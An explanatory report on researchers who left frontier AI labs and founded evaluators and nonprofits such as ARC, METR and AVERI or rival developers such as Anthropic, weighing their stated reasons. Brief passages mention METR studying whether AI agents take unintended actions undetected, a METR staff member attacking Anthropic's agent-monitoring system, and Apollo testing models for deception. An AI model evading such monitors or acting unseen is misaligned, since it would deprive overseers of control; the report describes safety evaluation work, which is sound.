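# Safety researchers who left AI labs to found evaluators and nonprofits

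## Who left, what they founded, and the explanations to be tested

Since 2021, researchers who worked on safety or policy at the leading AI companies have left to start their own organizations. Some founded nonprofits that test, audit, forecast or study advanced AI systems but do not build them. The main ones are the Alignment Research Center (ARC), METR, the AI Futures Project and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Others founded companies that compete with their former employers, mainly Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Safe Superintelligence. Founders in both groups thought advanced AI could be very dangerous, so that worry alone cannot explain why some founded nonprofits and others founded competitors.

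### Frontier labs and their safety staff

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The departures covered here are from three of them: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; and Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees and has since lost staff itself.

In this report, a "safety researcher" is anyone whose job at a frontier lab was alignment, evaluation, safeguards or the governance of advanced AI. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, worked on alignment. He ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI and, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*, led the research behind *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. In that method, people compare pairs of a system's behaviours and pick the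 better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the system learns to behave in ways the second model rates highly. Labs later used versions of this method to turn raw language models into usable assistants.

Other founders had done quite different safety work at the labs. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, helped OpenAI set safety targets and tested its code-writing models for misalignment before release, according to METR's profile of her. She also worked on scalable oversight, research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, did governance research on scenario planning at OpenAI. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, helped build Anthropic's information security programme.

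### Evaluators, auditors and 501(c)(3) nonprofits

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers typically give the model a task and some tools, such as a computer for running code, then score the result and repeat this over many tasks. An independent evaluator is an organization that tests models and is separate from their developers. METR first tested capabilities, from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research, and has since begun to study whether AI agents might take actions that no human intended and whether anyone would detect them.

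Independence in this sense refers to ownership. Evaluators still depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and METR takes no money from AI companies but accepts large amounts of free model usage from them. In the closest arrangement, an outside evaluator is embedded in a lab with continuing access to its models and staff. METR's *Updates* records a similar short stay in March 2026, when a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its agents.

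Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before he cofounded AVERI. His *The Launch of AVERI* defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, and assessment of their systems and practices against relevant standards, based on secure access to non-public information. An evaluator might establish that a model can write working software exploits. An auditor would start from the company's claim that its safeguards block requests for exploits, and would want to see the company's own test results before accepting it.

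Brundage calls AVERI a think tank that wants auditing to become effective and universal. He says it is not trying to be the auditor exactly, though it runs pilot projects. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes one in which AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off computing environment that kept the test questions and the model's weights confidential.

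Most of the outside bodies are US nonprofits under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code. They can raise money through gifts and fees for services, but they have no shares to sell to investors and may not pay out profits to their founders or donors. ProPublica's *Science And Technology Futures Inc*, a tax-filing database entry for an unrelated nonprofit, lists the purposes that qualify, which include scientific and educational work and "testing for public safety". Most of these bodies must file a yearly return, Form 990, which the public can read.

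### Why safety staff began to leave

The first departures came from OpenAI around the turn of 2021. Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, left with a group of colleagues who founded Anthropic, and Christiano left at the end of January. In a second wave, several top safety leaders left after OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days. TIME (2024) reported that their exits raised concern over the pace of development at OpenAI and across the industry. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to remove Altman and then reversed himself, stepped down in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team with him, resigned the same month and joined Anthropic instead of founding an organization.

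By 2026 similar complaints had reached Google DeepMind. Some researchers inside the big labs say that commercial pressure now outweighs safety, according to a syndicated news story carried by NDTV Profit, and more than 1,100 researchers at top labs signed a petition asking the US government to help slow AI development. The safety researcher Alex Turner resigned from DeepMind after objecting to its defence agreements. He was concerned about the military use of AI, whereas those who left OpenAI in 2024 were mostly alarmed by the speed of AI development. The same story describes AI safety as a coalition of camps whose priorities sometimes clash. "Left over safety" can therefore refer to several different disputes, and some departures involved hardly any dispute.

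### The organizations

The last two rows of the table are the rival developers, meaning new developers of advanced AI founded by people who left another.

| Organization | Founder from a lab | Former employer | Left | Founded | Legal form | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Paul Christiano | OpenAI | January 2021 | April 2021 (announced) | 501(c)(3) nonprofit | Theoretical research on alignment |
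| METR | Beth Barnes | OpenAI | 2022 | 2022, as a team inside ARC; separate from December 2023 | 501(c)(3) nonprofit | Evaluations of frontier models, reviews of labs' risk reports |
| Palisade Research | Jeffrey Ladish | Anthropic (as a consultant) | By 2023 | By 2023 | Nonprofit | Research on AI hacking abilities and on whether people can control AI agents |
| AI Futures Project | Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | April 2024 | 2024 | 501(c)(3) nonprofit | Forecasts and scenarios |
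| AVERI | Miles Brundage | OpenAI | October 2024 | 2025 | 501(c)(3) nonprofit | Research and pilot projects on auditing |
| Sampura Research | Rishub Jain, with Joshua Jacob | Google DeepMind | May 2026 (Jain) | 2026 | Nonprofit | Methods that combine human and AI judgement to oversee models |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and colleagues | OpenAI | From December 2020 | 2021 | Public benefit corporation | Trains and sells the Claude models |
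| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, with others | OpenAI | May 2024 | June 2024 | For-profit company | Develops its own models, with safe superintelligence as its only planned product |

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that the directors must weigh alongside the shareholders' returns.

ARC's dates are the clearest because Paul Christiano gave them himself. In *Announcing the Alignment Research Center*, posted on 26 April 2021, Christiano (2021) wrote that he had left OpenAI at the end of January and had since spent his time on planning, some theoretical research and time off. ARC then had one member. By early 2022 it had two researchers and was looking for one or two more (Alignment Research Center, *ARC is hiring!*). Brundage's launch post for AVERI, from early 2026, dates its founding to 2025.

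Published accounts disagree on when the AI Futures Project was founded. Wikiwand's *AI Futures Project*, a mirror of the Wikipedia article, gives October 2024 in its summary box and 2025 in its text. The organization's first tax return settles the year as 2024. The copy that Siviq reproduces covers 2024 and gives it as the year of formation. The return is under the name Artificial Intelligence Forecasting Inc., which the AI Futures Project lists as its former name, with the same federal identification number. The organization was already operating that year, since the return shows spending on pay and legal fees, and a small fee for a scenario workshop. The 2025 date probably comes from *AI 2027*, the scenario that made the group widely known in April 2025. The return gives no month, so October has weaker support than the year.

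Six of the eight organizations trace back to OpenAI. ARC, a nonprofit, and Anthropic, a developer, came out of it within months of each other. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, and Safe Superintelligence, a developer, did the same three years later. Which lab people left and when they left therefore don't fully explain why some founded nonprofits and others founded developers.

Legal form, however, divides the table perfectly: all the outside bodies are nonprofits, and both rival developers can take investors' money. That match alone doesn't explain the split, because founders choose a legal form to suit what they plan to do. The nonprofit form also doesn't in itself rule out training frontier models, since OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015.

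### What counts, and where the edges are

An organization counts as an outside body if its founder worked at a frontier lab and it does not train frontier models. The founder's motive is not a criterion, because including only people who left in protest would build one of the explanations into the sample. Nonprofit status is not required either, although every organization that qualifies has it. The comparison also includes rival developers whose founders left a frontier lab and made safety the new company's stated purpose.

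METR passes, but its history is more complicated than TIME's 2024 profile of Barnes suggests. The profile says that she left OpenAI in 2022 to found METR, but she first built an evaluation team, ARC Evals, inside ARC, the nonprofit run by Christiano, a former OpenAI colleague. The team announced in September 2023 that it would separate, and in December it became a standalone organization named METR. Christiano also served on METR's board and as a technical adviser, though he no longer has any affiliation with it. Counting ARC and METR as two independent decisions to found a nonprofit therefore overstates the pattern.

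Palisade is a weaker case. Palisade Research's biography of Ladish says only that he helped build Anthropic's security programme. The Foresight Institute's *Jeffrey Ladish* adds that he did so through his own consulting company, Gordian. A strict reading of "worked at" would exclude him. He is included because he did safety-relevant work inside a lab, but his path is less useful as evidence of what employees do, since a consultant has no staff job to give up.

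The AI Futures Project is included because of one person, Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI. Of his co-workers, Thomas Larsen came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment nonprofit, and Eli Lifland from forecasting and software work. Sampura plans to build a "judge", a system that combines people and AI models to assess whether another model is behaving as it should. It may well train models for that purpose, which the rule allows because such a judge is not a frontier model.

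Apollo Research, a London organization that tests frontier models for deceptive behaviour, does work much like METR's but falls just outside the group founded by people who left labs. Its lead founder, Marius Hobbhahn, came from doctoral research in machine learning and from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in the field. His public career includes no job at a frontier lab. So people can found an evaluator without having worked at a lab, and those who left labs are only part of the evaluation field.

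### Six candidate explanations

Founders, colleagues and critics have offered various reasons why some researchers who left built models and others did not. The reasons overlap, and one person could have acted on several.

- Some leavers believed that serious safety research needs frontier models of one's own, and founded companies in order to have them.
- Some feared that one more developer would add to racing, in which developers speed up or cut safety work because they expect a rival to get ahead, and so they stayed out of model-building.
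- Some wanted the independence to publish, criticize and advise governments without a developer's commercial interests or communications staff in the way.
- People carried on with what they already knew how to do, so that those who had run large training projects trained models again, while theorists, testers and policy researchers went on with theory, testing and policy.
- Training frontier models takes a great deal of capital and a skilled team, and only leavers who could raise the money and bring colleagues with them had that option.
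- Leavers who no longer trusted their former employer either set out to build the technology more carefully themselves or set up a body that could check the employer's work.

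## The 2020–21 OpenAI departures compared: the Alignment Research Center and Anthropic

Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano left OpenAI within weeks of each other in the winter of 2020–21, and their departures are the nearest thing to a controlled comparison. They had written papers together, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early list of research problems, and the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. *What just happened?*, an essay on the history of alignment research, describes Amodei as one of the main people behind the field's turn towards practical experiments, and Christiano's writings as the main intellectual case for it. Yet Amodei went on to run Anthropic, which trains frontier models, while Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, with himself as its only researcher.

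### December 2020 to June 2021

OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in May 2020 and soon afterwards launched its first commercial product, an interface that let outside developers use its models. In December its staff learned at a meeting that Amodei was leaving after nearly five years. In a friendly public statement on 29 December, OpenAI (2020) said that Amodei and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would probably involve less product development and more research. Sam Altman wished them well, and Amodei told his co-workers that they all shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work.

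Daniela Amodei recalled in a Stanford interview that McDowell (2026) introduced that seven people left OpenAI at first and others followed soon after. Christiano left at the end of January and announced ARC on 26 April. Anthropic launched publicly about a month later. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) put its funding at $124 million, six and a half times the average for a Series A, usually a start-up's first large investment round.

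In early 2021, outsiders could not easily tell the two departures apart. The wiki entry *Chris Olah* reprints an item from the blog Astral Codex Ten, written before ARC's launch, that lists Amodei, Christiano and others together as top alignment researchers who had left "en masse for poorly-understood reasons". It also described Amodei as working with a new nonprofit, the Cooperative AI Foundation, so both men seemed to be heading for nonprofit research.

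### Christiano's return to theory

A few days after announcing ARC, Christiano took questions online for two days, and one reader asked about the wave of departures. Christiano wrote in *AMA* (short for "ask me anything") that he left largely because he wanted to work on more conceptual and theoretical problems in alignment. He had generally expected to return to that work and thought there were "a variety of reasons" why OpenAI was not the best place for it, though he did not list them. He would probably have moved sooner if the departure of another safety researcher, Geoffrey Irving, had not made him manager of the alignment team.

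He said it was "definitely not a complete coincidence" that he left when the others did, though several real coincidences were also involved. Many of the people he used to talk with at OpenAI had gone, which made staying less valuable to him and talking to people outside more valuable. The exits had also led to a reorganization that affected OpenAI's safety work. He felt this was an unusually good time to change the management of his own team, but acknowledged that he might be rationalizing.

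In 2023 he gave TIME the same main reason. His doctorate was in learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from data, and he called theoretical research his "natural comparative advantage". He had spent four years on experiments mainly because few people were doing experimental work on alignment, and at OpenAI he could help get it started. He had also thought "a little bit" about policy influence. He said labs would need outside pressure to adopt responsible policies, and it would help if some of the people involved "aren't seen as lab partisans".

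Both accounts give returning to theory as Christiano's main reason for leaving. He made the remark about lab partisans later, after ARC had begun testing models for OpenAI and Anthropic and had an obvious interest in being seen as neutral, so it may reflect ARC's position in 2023 as much as his thinking in January 2021. He did not dwell on it, and said that returning to theory was "definitely the biggest thing".

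He chose theory as his comparative advantage because he thought he could now add most there, but he could also have carried on as an experimental team leader. When a reader asked which work he was proudest of, he named one candidate from each side. The first was making learning from human feedback more practical and getting people at OpenAI excited about it. The second was a line of theory that led to iterated amplification, a proposal in which a person, with help from copies of an AI assistant, produces the examples that train a stronger assistant. He also said that theory and experiment take skills that are not that different, though he would have been better at either if he had stuck to it.

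### ARC's first plan

In ARC's first months, Christiano wanted to find an algorithm, or at least the main ideas for one, that labs could adopt immediately and that would leave them much better placed for later alignment problems. He began with what he called low-stakes alignment, where no single decision by the AI system matters much. He thought he had about an even chance of finding an algorithm that "really looks on paper like it should just work" for powerful systems. By his account, most people around him thought success much less likely but were still glad he was trying.

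He then had to get the ideas into use. ARC would describe them publicly, talk to people at the labs, and consult for labs that wanted help applying them. It would also advise people who were pressing labs to take alignment seriously, so that they knew what to ask for. He thought that even if labs were slow to adopt a proposal, alignment researchers would be better off having one they could all argue for. He also hoped to offer concrete advice on algorithms and model release decisions. Labs that cared about alignment could use the advice, and others might follow it to look responsible to their employees, funders or competitors.

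ARC's plan depended on the labs, since ARC was not going to build the systems its ideas were meant for. OpenAI and its competitors had to be willing to listen, and they needed staff who could apply theoretical ideas to large models. That probably partly explains why Christiano took such an interest in the alignment team he had left.

Christiano expected to hire perhaps two researchers in 2021, starting with theorists, and then to double ARC's size every year or two if things went well. He did not expect to want to stop growing before ARC reached ten people. His announcement said that in the longer run ARC would also implement and study techniques from its theoretical work, and work on forecasting and strategy. It does not mention testing the labs' own models, although by 2023 this was a large part of what outsiders knew ARC for.

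### The Anthropic founders' reasons

In a 2023 *Fortune* interview, *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI*, Dario Amodei described a group that formed at OpenAI during the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Its members were more convinced than most of their colleagues that models would keep getting better, almost without limit, as developers used more computing power to train them. They were also more convinced that scale would not give a model the right values, so alignment needed work of its own. They trusted each other and wanted to work together, so they started Anthropic.

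In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation, Anthropic's co-founders explain how these beliefs fitted together. Some of OpenAI's research on scaling took place inside the safety team that Amodei had started, because forecasts of AI progress would help persuade people to take safety seriously. The group also wanted to train language models with human feedback, and the early models were not capable enough for that to work. They therefore saw making models bigger as part of safety research, and this view is also the root of their case for having frontier models of their own.

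Several of Anthropic's co-founders speak of duty and urgency. One says that none of them had wanted to found a company. Another felt that they "couldn't keep doing what we were doing at the place we were doing it". One co-founder recalls that after GPT-3 they could see what was coming, and had to act soon and together to have any influence over it. Someone else, probably Dario Amodei, says he wanted to decide how the work was done. He says that AI had come to require a lot of engineering and then a lot of capital, and that unless you set up the company yourself, the work repeats the mistakes that had alienated him from the tech industry.

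One Anthropic co-founder had joined OpenAI because it was a nonprofit where one could focus on safety. This co-founder was reluctant to leave and did not know whether having more AI labs was good for the world. After the group left, the co-founder argued "for a long time" for a nonprofit that would do only safety research, and accepted the idea of Anthropic only after "confronting the constraints". Nobody in the conversation specifies those constraints, but another co-founder mentions "the necessity for capital" in explaining why he gave up a physics professorship to join, and a nonprofit would have found it much harder to raise that kind of money.

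That disagreement is some of the best evidence in this comparison. A member of the group that built a frontier lab argued at length for an organization rather like ARC, then gave way. The group also settled on a public benefit corporation later, since Daniela Amodei told the Stanford audience that the right legal form "took a while to figure out". OpenAI's December statement about a project with more research and less product fits a group that had not yet decided.

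### Safety, trust and control

Press accounts usually give a shorter version. Fortune (2026), for example, describes Olah as one of seven employees who left OpenAI over concerns about AI safety. Dario Amodei gave a different account in June 2026, in Bloomberg's *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026). He said that he had disagreed with OpenAI about safety, but that this alone "is not sufficient to leave", since people disagree at Anthropic too. He said he left because he had come to feel that he could not trust people there, citing dishonesty and people whose values were not what they claimed. Business Today (2026) reported his remark that there is little point in arguing with people whose vision you do not share and whom you do not trust, but its summary still attributed his exit to concerns about safety and governance.

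His sister, Daniela Amodei, gave a milder version at Stanford in the first half of 2026. She said the founders were "running towards something" more than away from something, and wanted an organization with safety and responsibility at the forefront.

Amodei's distrust of OpenAI seems to have begun before he left. According to Tech Brew, an investigation by The New Yorker in April 2026 drew on more than 200 pages of notes that he took while working there. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes a New Yorker passage about the company's 2019 deal with Microsoft, which says that Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was that OpenAI keep its "merge-and-assist" promise to stop competing with any safety-minded project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a provision that let Microsoft block any merger,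 which would have made the promise nearly worthless. That quarrel was more than a year old when he resigned. This is mostly his side of the story, though, and by 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were fierce competitors, so he had an interest in portraying OpenAI badly.

A power struggle also played a part in the split. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* summarizes a report by Altman biographer Keach Hagey, who found plenty of evidence that safety mattered, but also a long conflict between Amodei and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. They clashed over whether OpenAI could one day sell AGI to governments or to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, an idea Amodei found unacceptable. Amodei also tried to limit Brockman's influence over the language models, and felt repeatedly passed over, for instance when he was left out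 of a meeting with Barack Obama. He had fought for control of large training projects and felt he was losing, which gave him a fairly direct reason to run such projects elsewhere.

### How the two departures differed

Amodei had led much of the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and had set OpenAI's research direction with Ilya Sutskever. His group brought its management structure to Anthropic. He and Daniela had between them managed all five of the other founders, and she thought most of the five had reported to both of them at some point. Some of the friendships went back about fifteen years. The group had also trained large models together, so they had already done one of the hardest parts of starting a frontier lab.

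Christiano had managed a small team at OpenAI and did not take it with him. In an online comment, Howie Lempel counted seven members, of whom four were still at OpenAI and none were at Anthropic. He warned against reading too much into the headcount, because it ignores seniority and leaves out people on other teams who had helped OpenAI pay attention to safety. Still, nobody from the team was with Christiano when he launched ARC. Anthropic began with a working group, while ARC began with only Christiano, who could not have trained a frontier model alone.

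His research did not need one either. Asked how many support staff an alignment organization should have, he remarked that an organization relying on lots of computers is "a whole different category of work". He agreed with the Anthropic founders that some safety research does need the best models. In his view, alignment was in much better shape if strong teams were applying the best known methods to state-of-the-art systems. He thought humanity might well fail simply by doing a poor job when it mattered, and that such teams were the best protection against this. Even if alignment turned out to need big new ideas, the same teams would test and adopt them. He had spent much of his time at OpenAI getting such a team going, and once it was running, he felt free to do the theory himself.

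The need for frontier models helps explain this split, but only because Amodei and Christiano planned different kinds of research. They could have split this way even if they agreed that somebody should do safety work on large models.

The founders also differed on timing. Christiano gave a median estimate of 2065 for transformative AI, which he defined as the point when the world economy doubles every four years, and roughly a one in four chance that it would arrive by 2040. He called these estimates unstable and asked readers not to hold him to them. A theoretical programme that might take several years to produce results makes sense on that schedule. Anthropic's founders, speaking several years later, recalled 2020 as a moment when they had to act soon, but they gave no dates. Urgency alone does not determine the choice of organisation, since Daniel Kokotajlo, whose group published the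 scenario *AI 2027*, expected very powerful AI within a few years and founded a nonprofit.

Christiano still thought OpenAI was a good place for people excited about applied alignment work. The team he had led continued under Jan Leike, and similar efforts had started elsewhere in the company. He added that he was less in touch than before and that his enthusiasm was tentative. He also thought it reasonable to consider DeepMind and Google, and ARC for anyone who suited it. Amodei spoke equally warmly of OpenAI in December 2020, but he founded a competitor, while Christiano founded an organization whose ideas he hoped OpenAI would use.

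In a 2026 New Yorker profile, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, Altman explained safety researchers' departures by saying that his "vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety. He may be right, but Christiano belonged to that tradition at least as much as Amodei did, and Christiano's answers show no sign of a quarrel with Altman.

### What one matched pair can show

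This comparison is mainly useful for ruling out explanations. Both men worried about advanced AI, left the same company in the same winter and expected models to keep improving with scale, so none of these can explain why only one of them built models.

Fear of adding to a race also poorly explains why some founders chose a nonprofit and others a lab. The one founder known to have doubted whether the world needed another lab co-founded Anthropic. Christiano did not give racing as a reason for choosing a nonprofit. When readers asked how his research might turn out to have done harm, he named several possibilities, including that alignment techniques might hasten dangerous AI, but said he felt fairly comfortable about this. He argued that even someone working full-time to advance AI would contribute only a small share of that effort, whereas he contributed a much larger share of the alignment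 work that would be lost if AI moved faster.

The founder who had lost trust in OpenAI started a rival, Anthropic, while the one who still recommended OpenAI started the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. This is surprising because an outside evaluator seems more likely to be founded by someone who no longer trusts a lab and wants to check up on it.

These two departures can't show which of the remaining differences mattered most, because the differences all occurred together. Amodei had a team, a research programme that needed computing power, a sense of urgency and a grievance, while Christiano left without colleagues and had a research programme that needed little more than time to think. Nobody can say what either man would have done if any one of these had been different. The reluctant Anthropic co-founder, for example, might have started something much like ARC if that person had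 left alone.

The two departures were connected, and the organizations later influenced each other. Christiano told TIME that he left partly because collaborators' departure to found Anthropic had reduced his incentive to stay. An Anthropic co-founder recalls first discussing with Christiano, in late 2022, what became the responsible scaling policy, a company's written commitment to add safety and security measures as its models reach set levels of capability. They began with the idea of a single cap on scaling until developers had solved certain safety problems, then moved to a series of thresholds. They agreed that a third party should develop the policy, since other companies would be less likely to adopt a rule that came from a competitor. Christiano designed a version, and Anthropic published its own within a month or two of his announcement. He was useful in that role because he did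 not work for a lab, much the same point he made to TIME about lab partisans.

### Did Christiano leave in protest?

Readers of the Astral Codex Ten item could easily conclude that Paul Christiano's departure from OpenAI was connected to the Amodei group's. He left a few weeks after them, he had led OpenAI's alignment team, and others who left that winter later accused the company's leadership of dishonesty.

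Christiano's own statements suggest that he did not leave in protest. He already intended to return to theory before the others left, and stayed longer than he wanted because the team needed a manager. Soon after quitting, he encouraged alignment researchers to work at OpenAI. By 2023 ARC was testing models for OpenAI, and he told TIME that his reasonable relationships with people there and at Anthropic had made this "particularly easy".

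There are reasons to discount some of Christiano's praise. ARC's plan depended on the goodwill of the labs, so he had a practical motive to be polite, and some people who left OpenAI in those years signed exit contracts that forbade criticism. He declined to speak for the others who had left. His praise covered only applied alignment work, and he said nothing in the same answer about how Altman ran the company. He also knew that safety researchers can make a lab look more responsible than it is, and he listed "social cover for irresponsible projects" among the ways his own work might do harm.

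But politeness explains his recommendation less well than it would explain silence, since he could have said only that he was leaving to do theory. His account also fits the following months, which he spent working alone on theory. The other departures probably determined when he left, but the only evidence for a stronger link is the timing and the fact that he chose not to list some of his reasons.

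## What later founders said about leaving

Christiano explained his departure within three months, while his memory was fresh and he was on good terms with OpenAI. Later founders' accounts vary more in timing and detail. Miles Brundage published his reasons during his last week at the company. Beth Barnes gave hers to a magazine about two years after she left. Jeffrey Ladish describes his work for Anthropic in a short public biography but doesn't mention why it ended. These statements are the most direct evidence about motive, since a career record wouldn't show, for example, that someone was tired of asking permission to publish. But they usually explain why someone left, and some of the reasons could just as easily have led to founding a rival developer as a nonprofit.

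### Daniel Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo gave up a philosophy doctorate to work at AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, and then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies worst-case outcomes. He joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in April 2024. He writes on his profile on the online forum LessWrong that he quit OpenAI "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the ...".

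He wrote this soon after leaving. In May 2024 a forum user quoted it in a reply to William_S, who had also resigned from OpenAI, and Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo* also quotes it. His profile still gives this reason in the same words, next to his current title of executive director of the AI Futures Project.

His complaint is narrow. He predicted how OpenAI would act at a future moment when, in his view, a great deal would depend on its conduct, and he doesn't mention its products of the time or the quality of its research. The prediction also concerned only OpenAI. Someone who distrusts one company can join another, as Jan Leike did when he moved to Anthropic a month later, or start a new one. Dario Amodei, who says he also left OpenAI because he had lost trust in people there, founded a competitor.

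Kokotajlo repeated the reason later in 2024, when he co-signed a letter to California governor Gavin Newsom about SB 1047, a state bill to regulate the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI opposed the bill. The signatories wrote, as quoted by The Decoder, that they had resigned from OpenAI because they "lost trust that it would safely, honestly, and responsibly" develop its AI systems. Apart from the addition of "honestly", this account matches the one on his profile, which counts in its favour.

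In September 2024 he told TIME that he thought AI systems were rapidly approaching AGI-level capabilities, and that he feared both catastrophe and the concentration of power in whoever controlled the systems. "A sane civilization would not be proceeding" with this technology, he said, until people had a better idea of how to keep it safe. These views give an obvious reason not to found a company to build it, since his worry about concentrated power would apply even to a careful developer, but he did not draw that conclusion in the interview. TIME also reported that he had valued his "freedom to speak up" above his equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit terms, so he wanted to be able to criticize the company even before he had an organization to do it from.

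### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, about two months after he resigned, Kokotajlo and twelve other people published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to TIME, eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

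The signatories argued that AI companies have a lot of private information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how serious the risks are. The companies have only weak obligations to share some of this with governments and none to share it with civil society. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, current and former staff are among the few people who can hold them accountable, but broad confidentiality agreements prevent staff from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

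They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

- A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and would not punish such criticism by interfering with a person's vested economic benefits.
- It would provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organization.
- It would support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well, as long as they protected trade secrets.
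- It would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. The signatories accepted that once a proper anonymous process existed, people should try it first.

All four principles concern the position of employees. The letter contains no advice about where people should go after they resign. Neel Nanda signed it under his own name while working at Google DeepMind, so he evidently saw no contradiction between agreeing with its diagnosis and staying at a frontier lab.

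Still, the letter bears on whether to found a developer, because it criticizes AI companies in general, not just OpenAI. The signatories wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" will not be enough to change this. A new developer with sincere founders and an unusual charter would face the same incentives. Anthropic, with its public benefit charter, is an attempt at the kind of solution the signatories thought insufficient. Their argument is a better reason to stay out of model-building than Kokotajlo's loss of confidence in OpenAI, but he was one of thirteen signatories, and nobody outside the group knows how much of the argument was his.

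The signatories also wanted staff to be able to raise concerns with independent organizations that have relevant expertise, which would give outside bodies a part in holding companies to account. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, however, makes forecasts and does not handle complaints.

### Miles Brundage

Brundage announced on 23 October 2024 that he would leave OpenAI two days later, after more than six years there. As senior adviser for AGI readiness, he advised the company's executives and board on whether OpenAI and the wider world were prepared for much more capable AI. In his public explanation, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he said he had decided to influence AI "from outside the industry rather than inside". He gave three reasons, which he said were hard to rank.

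One reason Miles Brundage gave for leaving OpenAI was the difficulty of publishing. He lacked time for research he thought important, and OpenAI had become so prominent, and its publications were reviewed from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about. He thought some limits were reasonable at a company and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules, but "for me the constraints have become too much". Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had placed increasingly restrictive limits on what he could say in published research. That is close to what he wrote, but it omits his point that the rules were defensible and no longer suited him.

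He also wanted to be less biased and to be seen that way. He thought it was hard to be impartial about an organization while working with its staff every day, and that people were right to question policy ideas from companies with money at stake. He believed, for example, that AI capabilities were improving very quickly and that policymakers needed to act more urgently, but people often dismiss such claims as hype when they come from the industry. Leaving meant losing some information about the most advanced systems, but he thought enough was public to make the case. He decided that credibility mattered more for his kind of work than access to a frontier lab.

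His remaining reason was that he had done much of what he set out to do. He had already told the executives and the board what he thought OpenAI needed to do and where the gaps were. He expected to be more effective outside OpenAI when working on the world's readiness, which included the regulation of OpenAI.

Brundage did not think others should follow him. He called a job at OpenAI "one of the most impactful things that most people could hope to do", and thought it especially valuable to work there on safety and security, or on capabilities and products while pushing for more caution. Regulation leaves many decisions about frontier AI to the companies, so the habits and standards of their staff matter a great deal. He thought policy research was more likely than safety or security work to be better done outside. In his farewell message to colleagues, which Obsolete's *End of an Era* reprints,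 he told them they had an obligation to speak up even when it was hard, and that people almost always overestimate how much it will harm them.

In the same post he wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other frontier lab, nor the world was ready for AGI. He added that OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial, and that being unready now is different from being on track to be unready when it matters.

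Of the five founders, Brundage comes closest to explaining outright why he didn't start or join a lab. He wanted to be outside the industry, and founding another AI company would again have given him commercial interests and people reviewing what he published. But he did not discuss founding a developer, and as a policy researcher he was perhaps never likely to found one. He also criticized the idea that democracies should race against autocratic countries, because he thought it would encourage people to cut corners on safety, though he did not connect that to his choice of a nonprofit.

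The journalist who writes Obsolete suspected there was more to Brundage's departure. Reports had just appeared that OpenAI wanted to become a for-profit public benefit corporation. Brundage had written in 2019 that its nonprofit status was part of what attracted him, although he had come to accept the for-profit arm it created that year. The article quotes an online commenter who inferred that Brundage had finished advising the executives because they were not listening. The journalist suggested that Brundage may have left politely because a harsh exit might scare off other safety-minded people, which could do harm if OpenAI's leaders were still open to persuasion. The journalist conceded that Brundage might simply have few complaints.

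A theory like this is hard to assess, because almost any courteous resignation would fit it. Better evidence comes from Brundage's acknowledgements, where he thanks Sam Altman and Jason Kwon, another OpenAI executive, among others, for input on earlier drafts. OpenAI had also offered to support his new work. Any grievances he had are unlikely to appear in a post that the chief executive commented on before it was published. His reasons for working outside OpenAI are easier to believe, since neither he nor the company had much to gain from exaggerating them.

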